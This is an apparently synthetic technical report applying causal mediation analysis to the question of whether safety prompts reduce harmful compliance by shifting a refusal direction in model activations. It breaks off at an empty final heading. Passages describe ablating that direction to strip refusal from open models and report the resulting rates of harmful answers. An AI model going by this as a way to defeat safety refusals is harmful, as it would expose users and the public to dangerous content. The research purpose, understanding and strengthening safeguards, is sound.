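# Testing Whether a Safety Intervention Works Through a Direction in a Model's Activations: Direct and Mediated Effects

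## The claim that a safety prompt works by moving activations

A safety prompt is text a developer adds to a language model's input, usually before the user's query, to make the model's answers safer. A typical one tells the model to be helpful and honest and to refuse requests for dangerous or unethical content. Its effect is easy to measure. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) removed a one-sentence instruction of this kind from the input to Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 13.81% to 26.53%, and the share of harmless requests it wrongly refused fell from 19.59% to 11.59%.

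How the text produces that effect is less clear, and Dherin and colleagues call the mechanism "poorly understood". One answer, from 2024, is that the prompt shifts the model's activations along a particular direction, and that this shift makes the model refuse. Statisticians study such causal claims about intermediate steps with causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a treatment into the part that runs through a chosen intermediate variable (the mediator) and the part that does not. Here the treatment is adding the safety prompt, the mediator is the model's position along the direction, and the outcome is whether the model refuses.

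### Activations, directions and projections

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update for every token position from the vector there and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the update to that position's vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its values at any given layer are activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

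A safety prompt placed before a query can change the activations throughout the query, even though the query's words stay the same, because activations at later positions depend on earlier ones. Each activation has hundreds or thousands of entries, so researchers look for a summary. A direction is a vector of length one in activation space that researchers claim represents a property such as refusal. The projection of an activation $x$ onto a direction $\hat r$ is the single number $x \cdot \hat r$, the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, the projection of the activation (5, 0) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3.

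Researchers can also change this projection directly while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations. In the example, adding $2\hat r$ raises the projection from 3 to 5 without changing any component perpendicular to the direction. Ablation removes a component of the activations, here by setting the projection to zero.

The usual way to find a refusal direction is a difference in means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each set, and subtracted:

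$$r = \text{mean}(x \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(x \mid \text{harmless}), \qquad \hat r = r / \lVert r \rVert$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as the chat format, and leaves their average difference. That difference isn't necessarily refusal. The same team's preview of the work, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), acknowledges that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no interpretation.

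### Where the claim comes from

The claim that safety prompts work by moving activations goes back to Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. They began with two possible explanations of how the prompts work. One was that models do not distinguish harmful queries from harmless ones very well, and a safety prompt sharpens the distinction. The other was that models already tell them apart but comply anyway, and the prompt makes refusal more likely.

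To decide between these, the researchers tested eight open chat models of about seven billion parameters each, including Llama 2, Vicuna, Orca 2 and two versions of Mistral. They used gpt-3.5-turbo to help write 100 harmful and 100 harmless queries, in pairs that share a verb, such as "how to construct a false narrative" and "how to construct a sturdy bridge". The two sets had nearly equal average lengths (14.0 and 13.8 tokens), so that wording or length alone could not separate their activations. The researchers ran each query without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts: the official Llama 2 prompt, the official Mistral prompt and a shortened Llama 2 prompt. They sampled 20 responses each time.

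The safety prompts changed behaviour considerably but unevenly. The official Llama 2 prompt cut Orca 2's compliance with harmful queries from 54% to 2%, and that of the first Mistral version from 65% to 20%. The shortened prompt reduced the same Mistral model's compliance only to 55%. Llama 2 complied with none of the harmful queries even without the prompt, so the visible effect of adding it was to raise refusals of harmless queries from 4% to 21%.

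Zheng and colleagues recorded the top layer's output activation at the last input token. They reduced these activations to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which the data vary most. They then fitted a logistic regression that uses a query's position in that plane to predict how often the model refuses it. Their "refusal direction" is the direction in which the predicted refusal rate increases, not a difference in means.

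Activations for harmful and harmless queries were already separated without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably widen the gap, which counts against the idea that safety prompts improve recognition of harmful queries. The prompts moved the activations in similar directions, usually with some component along the refusal direction, most clearly for harmful queries. The team concluded that safety prompts move queries in a "higher-refusal" direction and "consequently" raise the probability of refusal.

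That "consequently" claims more than the measurement shows. The regression mixed points with and without safety prompts. Prompted queries get more refusals, so the fitted direction will tend to align with the direction in which the prompts moved the points, even if that movement caused none of the refusals. The activations were also taken from the top layer's output at the last token, which is one linear step from the choice of the next token, so they would reflect an impending refusal however the model had arrived at it.

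The paper's second half is harder to dismiss. Directed Representation Optimization (DRO) replaces the words of the safety prompt with trainable vectors, freezes the model's weights, and adjusts the vectors so that harmful queries move up the refusal direction and harmless ones move down it. Write $f(x)$ for the regression's refusal score, $x_0$ for a query's activation under the original prompt and $x_\theta$ for its activation under the trained one. The core of the training loss is

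$$-\log \sigma\big(f(x_\theta) - f(x_0)\big) \ \text{ for harmful queries}, \qquad -\log\big(1 - \sigma(f(x_\theta) - f(x_0))\big) \ \text{ for harmless ones},$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two further terms preserve the separation of harmful from harmless queries and discourage changes to the rest of the top-layer activation.

Starting from the official Llama 2 prompt, DRO cut average compliance across the eight models from 9.8% to 1.6% on MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful questions, and from 10.3% to 1.4% on AdvBench, a set of harmful commands. Refusals of harmless queries also fell, from 7.1% to 2.0%. Without the refusal term in the loss, compliance on the two harmful sets was still 7.8% and 10.0%, so the reduction depended on pushing along that direction. Dherin and colleagues retrained DRO on Gemma 3 1B, and at one setting it lowered compliance with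 harmful requests from 13.81% to 8.92% and wrongful refusals from 19.59% to 10.66%.

So the refusal score is a good training target, but this doesn't show that it causes the better behaviour. A trained prompt can change activations at every layer and position, while the penalty on side effects covers only the last token at the top layer. Training may have produced other changes alongside the movement that the loss rewarded, and some of them may have contributed to the improvement.

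### Moving the projection by hand

Arditi and colleagues intervened directly on a direction in the models' activations, without changing the prompt. They reasoned that if one feature is instrumental in refusal, erasing it should block refusal and injecting it should produce it. They tried both on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions before the team ablated the direction, and far fewer afterward. The team counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Because that test is crude, they also ran a safety classifier over the answers, and it flagged many more as unsafe after the ablation than before. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, ablating the direction raised Qwen 7B's share of harmful answers from 7.0% to 79.2%. The team also added the full difference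 in means while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

Later work supports the general finding, with qualifications. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding refusal directions generally raises refusal rates, by a lot in Llama and less in Gemma. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that some kinds of refusal depend on more than one direction.

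The two 2024 papers use "refusal direction" for two different vectors. Zheng and colleagues derive theirs from refusal rates at the top layer, with safety prompts in the data. Arditi's team uses the contrast between harmful and harmless instructions, at a layer chosen because interventions there worked well. The preview by Arditi's team describes the shift that Zheng and colleagues found as lying in "an alternative direction" to the one that separates harmful from harmless inputs. So even if safety prompts push activations along the first vector and the second controls refusal, it doesn't follow that safety prompts work through the second. From here on, "refusal direction" means the second vector, the difference in means.

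### Three claims in one

Settling on a single direction does not rescue the argument, because "the safety prompt works through the refusal direction" can mean any of these:

1. Adding the safety prompt changes the projection.
2. Changing the projection can change whether the model refuses.
3. The safety prompt changes whether the model refuses *because* it changes the projection.

Measuring activations with and without the prompt can show that the prompt moves the projection, and steering and ablation can show that changing the projection can change behaviour. Even together, these experiments do not establish that the prompt changes behaviour by moving the projection.

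To see why, suppose a model refuses whenever its projection exceeds 5, and also whenever a separate circuit is on. This circuit picks up the instruction to refuse directly from the safety prompt. For some query, the projection is 1 without the safety prompt. Adding the prompt raises it to 3 and switches the circuit on.

| Safety prompt | Projection | Separate circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 1 | Off | Complies |
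| Present | 3 | On | Refuses |
| Absent | Steered to 6 | Off | Refuses |
| Absent | Set to 3 | Off | Complies |
| Present | Held at 1 | On | Refuses |

The prompt moves the projection, and steering the projection to 6 produces a refusal. But applying the prompt's shift without the prompt has no effect, and the prompt keeps its full effect when the shift is removed. The shift is therefore a by-product, and the prompt's effect comes entirely from the circuit. A research team that had only measured the shift and run the steering experiment would have wrongly credited the effect to the direction.

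In this model, the prompt's shift is too small to affect the outcome, although a larger shift along the same direction would. Arditi and colleagues added enough to move the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, but a safety prompt may not move a query that far. The prompt also affects the outcome by a second route. Either problem could occur in a real model.

Llama 2 does seem to have a second route. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from several models, then tested them with and without their default system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Llama 2's default is a long safety prompt. The altered 7B model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without the prompt and 22.6% with it. The figures were 61.0% and 6.9% for the 13B model, and 62.9% and 4.4% for the 70B model. The projection was zero in both conditions, so the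 prompt cannot have worked by moving it. The team guessed that the altered models had lost their built-in refusal but could still follow an explicit instruction to avoid harmful content. The Qwen results fit that guess. Qwen's default prompt contains no such instruction, and the altered 7B model gave harmful answers to 74.8% of requests without the prompt and 79.2% with it.

These figures don't show how much the second route contributes when the direction is in place, because removing the direction may have changed how much the prompt matters. An intact Llama 2 also hardly ever complied with plain harmful requests in either team's tests, so on those requests the prompt has almost no effect to divide between the routes.

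The word "mediated" in the title of Arditi and colleagues' paper is therefore easy to misread. They use it to mean that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". Removing it mostly stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model start refusing harmless ones. This claim is about refusal in general, and their main experiments don't compare a model's behavior with and without a particular prompt. In mediation analysis, the word describes the effect of a particular treatment, and the indirect effect, the part that runs through the mediator, can be anything from none of the total to all of it. A direction could be necessary and sufficient in their sense and still carry none of a given safety prompt's effect, as in the made-up model.

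A more direct test removes the activation shift that a particular prompt causes, or adds it without the prompt. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, did this with a prompt that clinicians had helped to write, "without assuming complete mediation". It remains to be tested whether a safety prompt changes behaviour because it moves the projection, and how much of its effect comes from that movement. Mediation analysis can estimate that share only under certain assumptions, so the test must also check which of them hold in experiments on activations.

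## Direct, indirect and interaction effects defined

Measuring how much of a safety prompt's effect is mediated by the projection requires comparing four combinations. The prompt is either present or absent, and the projection has either the value it takes with the prompt or the value it takes without it. Ordinary runs of a model supply only two of these combinations, because adding the prompt also changes the projection. In the other two, the prompt is present but the projection has its value from a run without the prompt, or the prompt is absent but the projection has its value from a run with it.

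The epidemiologists Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, set out to separate an exposure's direct effect on disease from its effect through an intermediate variable. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) illustrates the problem with a trial in which quitting smoking reduces both high blood pressure and heart attacks. The task is to find how much of the reduction in heart attacks occurs without any change in blood pressure. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, extended the definitions to cover effects along any chosen set of causal paths.

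### The four cells

The notation here follows Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*. Let $t = 1$ when the safety prompt is present and $t = 0$ when it is absent. For a given query, $M(t)$ is the projection that results under condition $t$, and $Y(t, m)$ is the outcome when the prompt is in condition $t$ and the projection equals $m$. Putting the two together gives

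$$Y(t, M(t')),$$

the outcome with the prompt on or off ($t$) and the projection at the value it takes with the prompt on or off ($t'$). When $t$ and $t'$ agree, this is an ordinary run. When they differ, it is a crossed cell, which statisticians call a "cross-world" quantity. Nobody can observe one in a patient, who cannot be both treated and untreated. A researcher can at least try to construct one inside a language model.

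Each query has its own value of $M(t')$. Suppose the prompt raises one query's projection from 1 to 3 and another's from 2 to 7. To compute $Y(1, M(0))$, we give the model the prompt but hold the first query's projection at 1 and the second's at 2. We average over queries afterward.

Here is a constructed example, with the percentage of harmful queries that a model refuses in each cell:

| | Projection as without the prompt, $M(0)$ | Projection as with the prompt, $M(1)$ |
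|---|---|---|
| Prompt absent, $t = 0$ | 20 | 50 |
| Prompt present, $t = 1$ | 40 | 90 |

Every effect is a difference between cells, in percentage points:

| Effect | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | $Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))$ | 90 − 20 = 70 |
| Pure indirect effect | $Y(0,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))$ | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Total indirect effect | $Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0))$ | 90 − 40 = 50 |
| Pure direct effect | $Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))$ | 40 − 20 = 20 |
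| Interaction | $Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(1)) + Y(0,M(0))$ | 90 − 40 − 50 + 20 = 20 |

"Direct" means only that the effect doesn't pass through the chosen mediator. A prompt's direct effect on refusal can pass through dozens of layers and any number of other directions in the activations.

The made-up model in the previous section has a separate circuit for reading the instruction to refuse. The rows of its table, apart from the steering run, are the four cells for a single query. The total effect and the pure direct effect are both 1, and the two indirect effects and the interaction are 0.

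### Why the pieces need an interaction term

The pure direct and pure indirect effects in the constructed example add up to 50 points, 20 short of the total. The interaction makes up the difference, and it always does:

$$\underbrace{Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))}_{\text{pure direct}} + \underbrace{Y(0,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))}_{\text{pure indirect}} + \underbrace{Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(1)) + Y(0,M(0))}_{\text{interaction}}$$

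In the sum of the direct, indirect and interaction effects, the crossed cells $Y(1,M(0))$ and $Y(0,M(1))$ cancel, as does one copy of $Y(0,M(0))$. This leaves the total effect, $Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))$. The result requires no assumption about how the model works.

In a linear model, where the prompt and the projection each add a fixed amount to the outcome, the interaction is zero and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Refusal rarely fits such a model. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an extreme example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so both pure effects are zero and the patient's recovery is due entirely to the interaction. A safety prompt could work the same way if it supplied an instruction that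 the model followed only when the projection was high enough, and also raised the projection to that level.

Interaction can also be negative. If the model answers a query without the prompt but refuses it when either or both of the projection and the other routes change, the interaction for that query is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A query that the model refuses only when both change has an interaction of +1. An average interaction near zero can therefore come from a mixture of these two kinds of query, so it does not show that the projection and the other routes act independently.

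### Two answers to "how much is mediated?"

The share mediated is an indirect effect divided by the total effect. In the constructed example, it is 30/70 (43%) with the pure indirect effect and 50/70 (71%) with the total indirect effect. Both figures are correct. The total indirect effect equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction, so the figures differ only in whether the interaction is counted as mediated.

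The 20 points of interaction can be counted as mediated, because they would vanish if the prompt stopped moving the projection, or as direct, because they would also vanish if the prompt had no other route to the outcome. Adding them to the pure direct effect gives what Robins called the total direct effect, here 40 points. Imai and colleagues show that the direct and indirect effects sum exactly to the total effect under either choice. Here the total is 20 direct plus 50 indirect, or 40 direct plus 30 indirect.

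The choice between the pure and total indirect effects depends on the purpose. A developer who hopes to replace the prompt with steering needs the pure indirect effect, since there will be no prompt to interact with the projection. A developer who keeps the prompt but fears that later training will stop it from moving the projection needs the total indirect effect, because that is how many points would be lost. The total indirect effect also seems the more natural reading of the claim that a prompt "works through" the refusal direction. A large gap between the two means that much of the effect of shifting the projection occurs only when the prompt is present.

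The literature uses one name for both indirect effects. Pearl introduced the indirect effect with the treatment withheld, which is the pure indirect effect. In his example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin affects the disease. He imagines denying a patient the drug but giving as much aspirin as the patient would have taken with it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig et al., 2020) applied mediation analysis to components of language models such as individual neurons, using gender bias as the test case. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) gives a formula for Vig et al.'s "natural indirect effect" in which the input also stays unchanged while the mediator takes its altered value.

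Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use "natural indirect effect" for the total indirect effect rather than the pure one, and explain the switch in a footnote. Jiang, Hughes and Hejazi (2026) do the same in *Evaluating Causal Indirect Effects When Mediators Are Left-Censored*, in the formula they estimate for a trial of antibody treatments for COVID-19. Imai and colleagues apply the name to both effects and distinguish them by the treatment condition. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* combines the terms, calling them "pure natural" and "total natural" indirect effects. From here on, this report uses "pure indirect effect" and "total indirect effect", whatever name the original paper uses. It uses "natural effects" for the whole family in which each query keeps its own value of the mediator.

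Even these names depend on which condition is the baseline. If a researcher describes the experiment as removing the safety prompt, the baseline is the model with the prompt, and the pure indirect effect of removal is $Y(1,M(0)) - Y(1,M(1))$, or −50 points out of a total of −70. That is a share of 71%, whereas the pure indirect effect of *adding* the same prompt gives 43%. Pearl showed that, in general, the indirect effect of a change is closely tied to the direct effect of the reverse change. A paper that reports a share therefore needs to state the baseline as well as the type of indirect effect.

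### Shares below zero and above 100%

The direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs, so calling one a "share" of the total effect can mislead. Pearl's example is a birth-control pill that doctors suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also promotes thrombosis, so the pill could raise the risk directly and lower it indirectly by preventing pregnancies.

A safety prompt might do something similar. Imagine one that moves the projection toward refusal but also tells the model to be as helpful as possible. The refusal rates might be:

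| | $M(0)$ | $M(1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt absent | 20 | 60 |
| Prompt present | 10 | 50 |

The total effect is 30 points, both indirect effects are 40 and the pure direct effect is −10, so the share mediated is 133%. If the values in the two crossed cells are swapped, the indirect effects become −10 and the share becomes −33%, because the prompt's effect on the projection now lowers refusals even though the prompt raises them overall.

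Such shares occur in practice. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They asked whether a photo showed a man or a woman in a given occupation, then reversed the gender in the question. At layer 31 of the language part of LLaVA-1.5-13B, on one set of photographs, the total effect was −0.148 and the indirect effect was −0.165, on a scale based on the model's raw scores for its answers. The direct effect was therefore +0.017, and the ratio of indirect to total effect was 111.5%. Their indirect effect has the same form as the total indirect effect, but the mediator is a layer's whole activation, not a projection. By default, their intervention also moved that activation only 40% of the way to its value in the other run, so the ratio isn't the share for a complete swap.

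The share is even less reliable when the total effect is close to zero. If a prompt adds 40 points through the projection and removes 40 by other routes, the total is zero and the share is undefined, even though the projection has a large effect. If the other routes removed 39 points instead, the total would be 1 point and the share 4,000%, and a small sampling error in the total could change the share drastically. The effects in percentage points remain meaningful in all these cases, and a share reported without them can be very misleading.

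### Holding the projection at one chosen value

The natural effects let each query keep its own projection. The controlled direct effect fixes the projection at one value $m$ for every query, with and without the prompt:

$$\text{CDE}(m) = Y(1, m) - Y(0, m).$$

The controlled direct effect is defined separately for each value of $m$, and its values can differ widely. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because without treatment the patient would take no aspirin. The controlled direct effect is also zero with aspirin fixed at none, but positive with aspirin fixed at an effective dose. The controlled effects in the constructed refusal example could likewise take many values, and they can't be calculated from its four cells because each cell mixes queries with different projections.

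The controlled direct effect is the better choice when someone will actually fix the mediator. Anyone with access to an open model's weights can remove its refusal direction, and a developer may want to know how much protection a safety prompt still gives afterward. When Arditi and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B with the direction removed, the default prompt still reduced harmful answers, with a controlled direct effect of −57.3 points at $m = 0$. Calculating this effect doesn't require knowing what any query's projection would have been if the direction had not been removed.

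Controlled effects are a poor guide to how a prompt works in an intact model, though. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* points out that they do not decompose the total effect. Pearl explains that there is no "controlled indirect effect" to add to the controlled direct effect to get the total, because holding variables constant can block the route through the mediator but not the direct route.

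Subtracting the direct effect measured at a fixed projection from the total effect does not always give the mediated effect. Suppose a model refuses only when the safety prompt is present *and* its projection exceeds 2. A harmful query has a projection of 4 with or without the prompt, so adding the prompt turns compliance into refusal. With the projection fixed at zero, the model complies either way. Ablating the direction therefore removes the prompt's entire effect, and subtraction would count all of it as mediated. But the prompt only needs the projection to be above 2 and doesn't change it. $M(0)$ and $M(1)$ are both 4, so both indirect effects are zero.

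The difference between the total effect and the controlled direct effect is useful in itself. Robins and Greenland describe it as the part of an exposure's effect on disease that controlling the intermediate variable could prevent. In this example, the difference equals the prompt's entire benefit, because an attacker could destroy all of that benefit by removing the direction.

Zhao and colleagues also call their effects "controlled", but they mean that the researcher forces the activation to change. They don't fix it at one value for every input, so their effects are not controlled direct effects as defined here.

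### What a researcher must specify first

These quantities are undefined until the experimenter specifies what "without the prompt" means. The simplest comparison is with no text at all. But a safety prompt also makes the input longer and moves the query further from its start, and either change could affect the activations regardless of what the prompt says. Neutral text of the same length keeps those features constant. Suppose that such text alone raised refusals from 20% to 30% in the constructed example. The total effect of the safety prompt would then be 60 percentage points instead of 70, and both crossed cells could change too, since $M(0)$ would now come from runs with the neutral text. Comparing with no text is suitable for a developer deciding whether to add a prompt, while comparing with neutral text is suitable for testing a claim about what the prompt's content does.

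The choice of comparison prompt can also change how much the two indirect effects differ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had GPT-2 small complete sentences with the right name, and ranked its attention heads (the components that move information between token positions) by each indirect effect. When the comparison prompt only swapped the names, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.919. With a comparison prompt that differed more, the correlation fell to 0.509. Adding or deleting a whole safety prompt is a much bigger change than swapping two names, so the pure and total indirect effects of a safety prompt may not be close.

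The definition of the mediator must also specify a layer. Imai and colleagues require only that a mediator come after the treatment and before the outcome, and leave the choice among such variables to scientific theory. They note that for a child's flu vaccine, a virologist might choose antibodies, while a social scientist might choose the parents' signing of a form about the risks. Similarly, the projection at any layer could serve as the mediator. Information from the safety prompt that bypasses the refusal direction at layer 10 may have moved into it by layer 20. Its influence then counts as direct if the mediator is the projection at layer 10, and indirect if it is the projection at layer 20. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Zhao and colleagues found a share of 33% at the first language layer, 59% at layer 16 and 65% at layer 31. On a second set of photographs, the shares at the same layers ranged only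 from 24% to 28%, so the share also depends on the inputs.

The safety prompt's own tokens have no counterparts in a run without it, so $M(0)$ and $M(1)$ can be matched only at positions that both runs share, such as the query's tokens and the formatting after them. If the mediator is the projection at the last input token alone, any effect that reaches the answer through earlier positions counts as direct. If the mediator covers every shared position, $M(t)$ is a list of projections, and the indirect effect is the effect of changing all of them together.

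The outcome could be whether the model refuses or whether its answer is harmful. These differ when a model gives safe advice without refusing, or opens with an apology and then supplies the dangerous details. A prompt might produce refusals mostly through the projection and safer answers mostly by other routes, so the mediated share for one outcome can't be used as an estimate for the other.

The shares also depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Converting the refusal rates in the constructed example to log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, changes the shares from 43% and 71% to 39% and 73%. The scale can matter much more than this. When Zhao and colleagues used the probability of the answer "yes" as the outcome, the indirect effect was identical at every layer because the probabilities had saturated. When they used the raw scores instead, the effect differed between layers.

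## What must be assumed when the mediator is only observed

Ordinary runs of a model never produce the crossed cells, so a researcher who only observes the model has to infer them. The usual method is to run a set of queries with and without the safety prompt, record the projection and whether the model refuses, and fit two regressions. The first predicts the projection from the presence of the prompt, with slope $a$. The second predicts refusal from both the prompt and the projection, with slope $b$ on the projection. The estimated indirect effect is $a \times b$. If the prompt raises the projection by 2 on average, and refusals rise by 10 percentage points per unit of projection among runs in the same condition, the estimate is 20 percentage points.

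This design requires only that the researcher can read the activations, so it is easy to run but gives weak evidence. The product $a \times b$ is an indirect effect only under several assumptions, which the researcher can't check from the regressions.

### The assumptions

Let $T$ be the prompt condition, $M$ the projection and $Y$ the outcome in an actual run. Let $X$ be whatever the researcher knows about the query before adding the prompt, such as its topic.

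Consistency connects the runs to the hypothetical quantities. If $T = t$, then $M = M(t)$, and if $M = m$ as well, then $Y = Y(t, m)$. A prompted run with a projection of 3 therefore gives $Y(1, 3)$ for that query. For the crossed cells, *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) also requires that $Y(t, M(t')) = Y(t, m)$ whenever $M(t') = m$. As Imai and colleagues point out, this rules out an outcome that responds differently to the same mediator value depending on how it arose. A projection of 3 produced by the prompt must have the same effect as one set by hand. This condition is restrictive here because two activations can have the same projection and differ in every other direction.

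Sequential ignorability has two parts:

$$\{Y(t', m), M(t)\} \perp T \mid X \qquad \text{(no confounding of the prompt)}$$

$$Y(t', m) \perp M(t) \mid T = t, X \qquad \text{(no confounding of the projection)}$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the variables after the bar are held fixed. The first line requires the prompted and unprompted runs to use comparable queries. The second line requires the projection to be as good as random among runs that share a condition and a value of $X$, so that queries with high projections are not also more likely to be refused for some other reason.

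Positivity requires every kind of query to appear in both conditions, and every relevant projection to have some chance of occurring in both. If prompted harmful queries never have a projection below 4, we cannot estimate from the data alone how often the model would refuse them at a projection of 1.

In addition, $X$ may contain only variables that the prompt did not change. Imai and colleagues stress that their result fails if the projection is as good as random only after adjusting for something the prompt affected. This requirement is stricter than the usual meaning of "sequential ignorability", and Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012) report in *Semiparametric Theory for Causal Mediation Analysis* that Robins and Richardson object to the name for that reason.

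### The mediation formula

Under these assumptions, Imai and colleagues prove that ordinary runs determine all four cells. For a projection sorted into a finite number of levels, their theorem amounts to

$$E[Y(t, M(t'))] = \sum_x \sum_m E[Y \mid T = t, M = m, X = x] \; P(M = m \mid T = t', X = x) \; P(X = x).$$

For example, to estimate the average of $Y(1, M(0))$, we start with one kind of query and find the refusal rate among *prompted* runs at each level of the projection. We average those rates, weighting each level by how often it occurs in *unprompted* runs on queries of that kind. We then average over the kinds of query. Subtracting the result from the ordinary refusal rate with the prompt gives the total indirect effect.

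This formula reduces to the product $a \times b$ when refusal depends linearly on the prompt and the projection, with no interaction between them.

### Why randomising the prompt is not enough

A researcher can remove confounding of the prompt's effect by assigning the prompt at random or, better, by running every query both with and without it. The projection's effect on refusal can still be confounded, and the query's harmfulness is an obvious confounder. Harmful queries have higher projections almost by construction, because the refusal direction comes from contrasting harmful with harmless instructions. Models also refuse harmful queries more often, possibly through mechanisms that don't involve the projection.

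In this constructed example, the projection has no effect on refusal. Half the queries are harmful and half are harmless.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| High projection, no prompt | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| High projection, prompt | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Refused, no prompt | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Refused, prompt | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The prompt raises refusals by 20 points, and none of that effect is mediated by the projection. With the prompt, the model refuses 90% of harmful queries and 10% of harmless ones, whether the projection is high or low. Three quarters of the prompted queries with high projections are harmful, so the model refuses 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70% of them. For low projections the proportions are reversed, and the rate is 30%. Without the prompt, 25% of projections are high, so a researcher who ignores harmfulness would use the formula to put $Y(1, M(0))$ at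 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30 = 40%. The researcher would then estimate a total indirect effect of 50 − 40 = 10 points, or half the total effect, although the true indirect effect is zero.

Applying the formula separately to harmful and harmless queries gives 90% and 10%, which average to 50%, and the spurious effect disappears. But this works only because harmfulness is the one confounder in the example and the researcher has recorded it.

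Imai and colleagues found the same problem in a randomised experiment on people. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley showed 136 students one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, one framed around free speech and the other around public order. They wanted to know whether the public-order report made students less tolerant of the Klan by making public order seem more important. They assigned the reports at random but could not randomise how important each student considered public order. Conservative students might have cared more about public order and also been more sympathetic to the Klan, whichever report they saw.

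In language models, the topic of a conversation can be a confounder, as ideology is in that example. In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) looked for the components that carry a question's effect on the toxicity of the answer. They studied the MLPs, the blocks that process each token position separately, in two small models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini. They ran both models on RealToxicityPrompts, and GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's responses and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. They sorted the queries into three topic clusters, whose toxicity rates ranged from 6.6% to 8.7% for Bloomz. Then they estimated each MLP's average indirect effect from recorded activations, with and without weights that balanced the topics.

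After the adjustment, the estimated effects fell less steeply from one MLP to the next, especially in Bloomz, so toxicity looked less localised, with more MLPs contributing to it. This is good evidence that adjusting for topic can change the estimates, but weaker evidence that the adjusted estimates are right, because three clusters describe topics only coarsely. The team also recorded activations while the models were writing their responses, so some activations may reflect toxic words the models had already written. The obvious check is to disable the MLPs the team identified and see whether toxicity falls, but they left this for future work.

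Fotouhi and colleagues also point out that positivity may fail, because a question completely determines the activations it produces. They compressed the questions and activations to 25 dimensions each to make overlap more likely. The same problem arises when testing a safety prompt. If $X$ is the full text of the query, each query has only one projection in each condition, so there is no variation to compare. If $X$ is a coarse label such as "harmful", projections vary within each category, but so does everything else about the queries. The label is enough only if whatever changes the projection within a category affects refusal in no other way.

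### Two positive averages and a negative effect

One experiment can measure how far the prompt moves the projection, and a second can steer the projection to measure its effect on refusal. Each gives a sound average effect without the confounding, but multiplying the two averages can give the wrong sign for the mediated effect.

Suppose the projection is either low or high, and the prompt affects refusal only through it:

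| Share of queries | Prompt's effect on the projection | Effect of a high projection on refusal | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 40% | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prompt's average effect on the projection is +0.2, and the projection's average effect on refusal is −0.2 + 0.4 = +0.2. The product of these effects is +0.04, but the true indirect effect is −0.2, because the prompt moves the projection only in queries where a high projection prevents refusal. *Experimental Identification of Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2009) gives a four-group example with the same three averages and uses it to reject the claim that two statistically significant effects establish a mechanism.

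Subtraction would have worked here because the prompt has no direct effect at any projection, so the total effect of −0.2 is entirely indirect. In general, subtracting a controlled direct effect is valid if, for each query, that effect is the same at every value of the projection. The previous section's examples show why a model might not meet this condition.

### Activations that feed both routes

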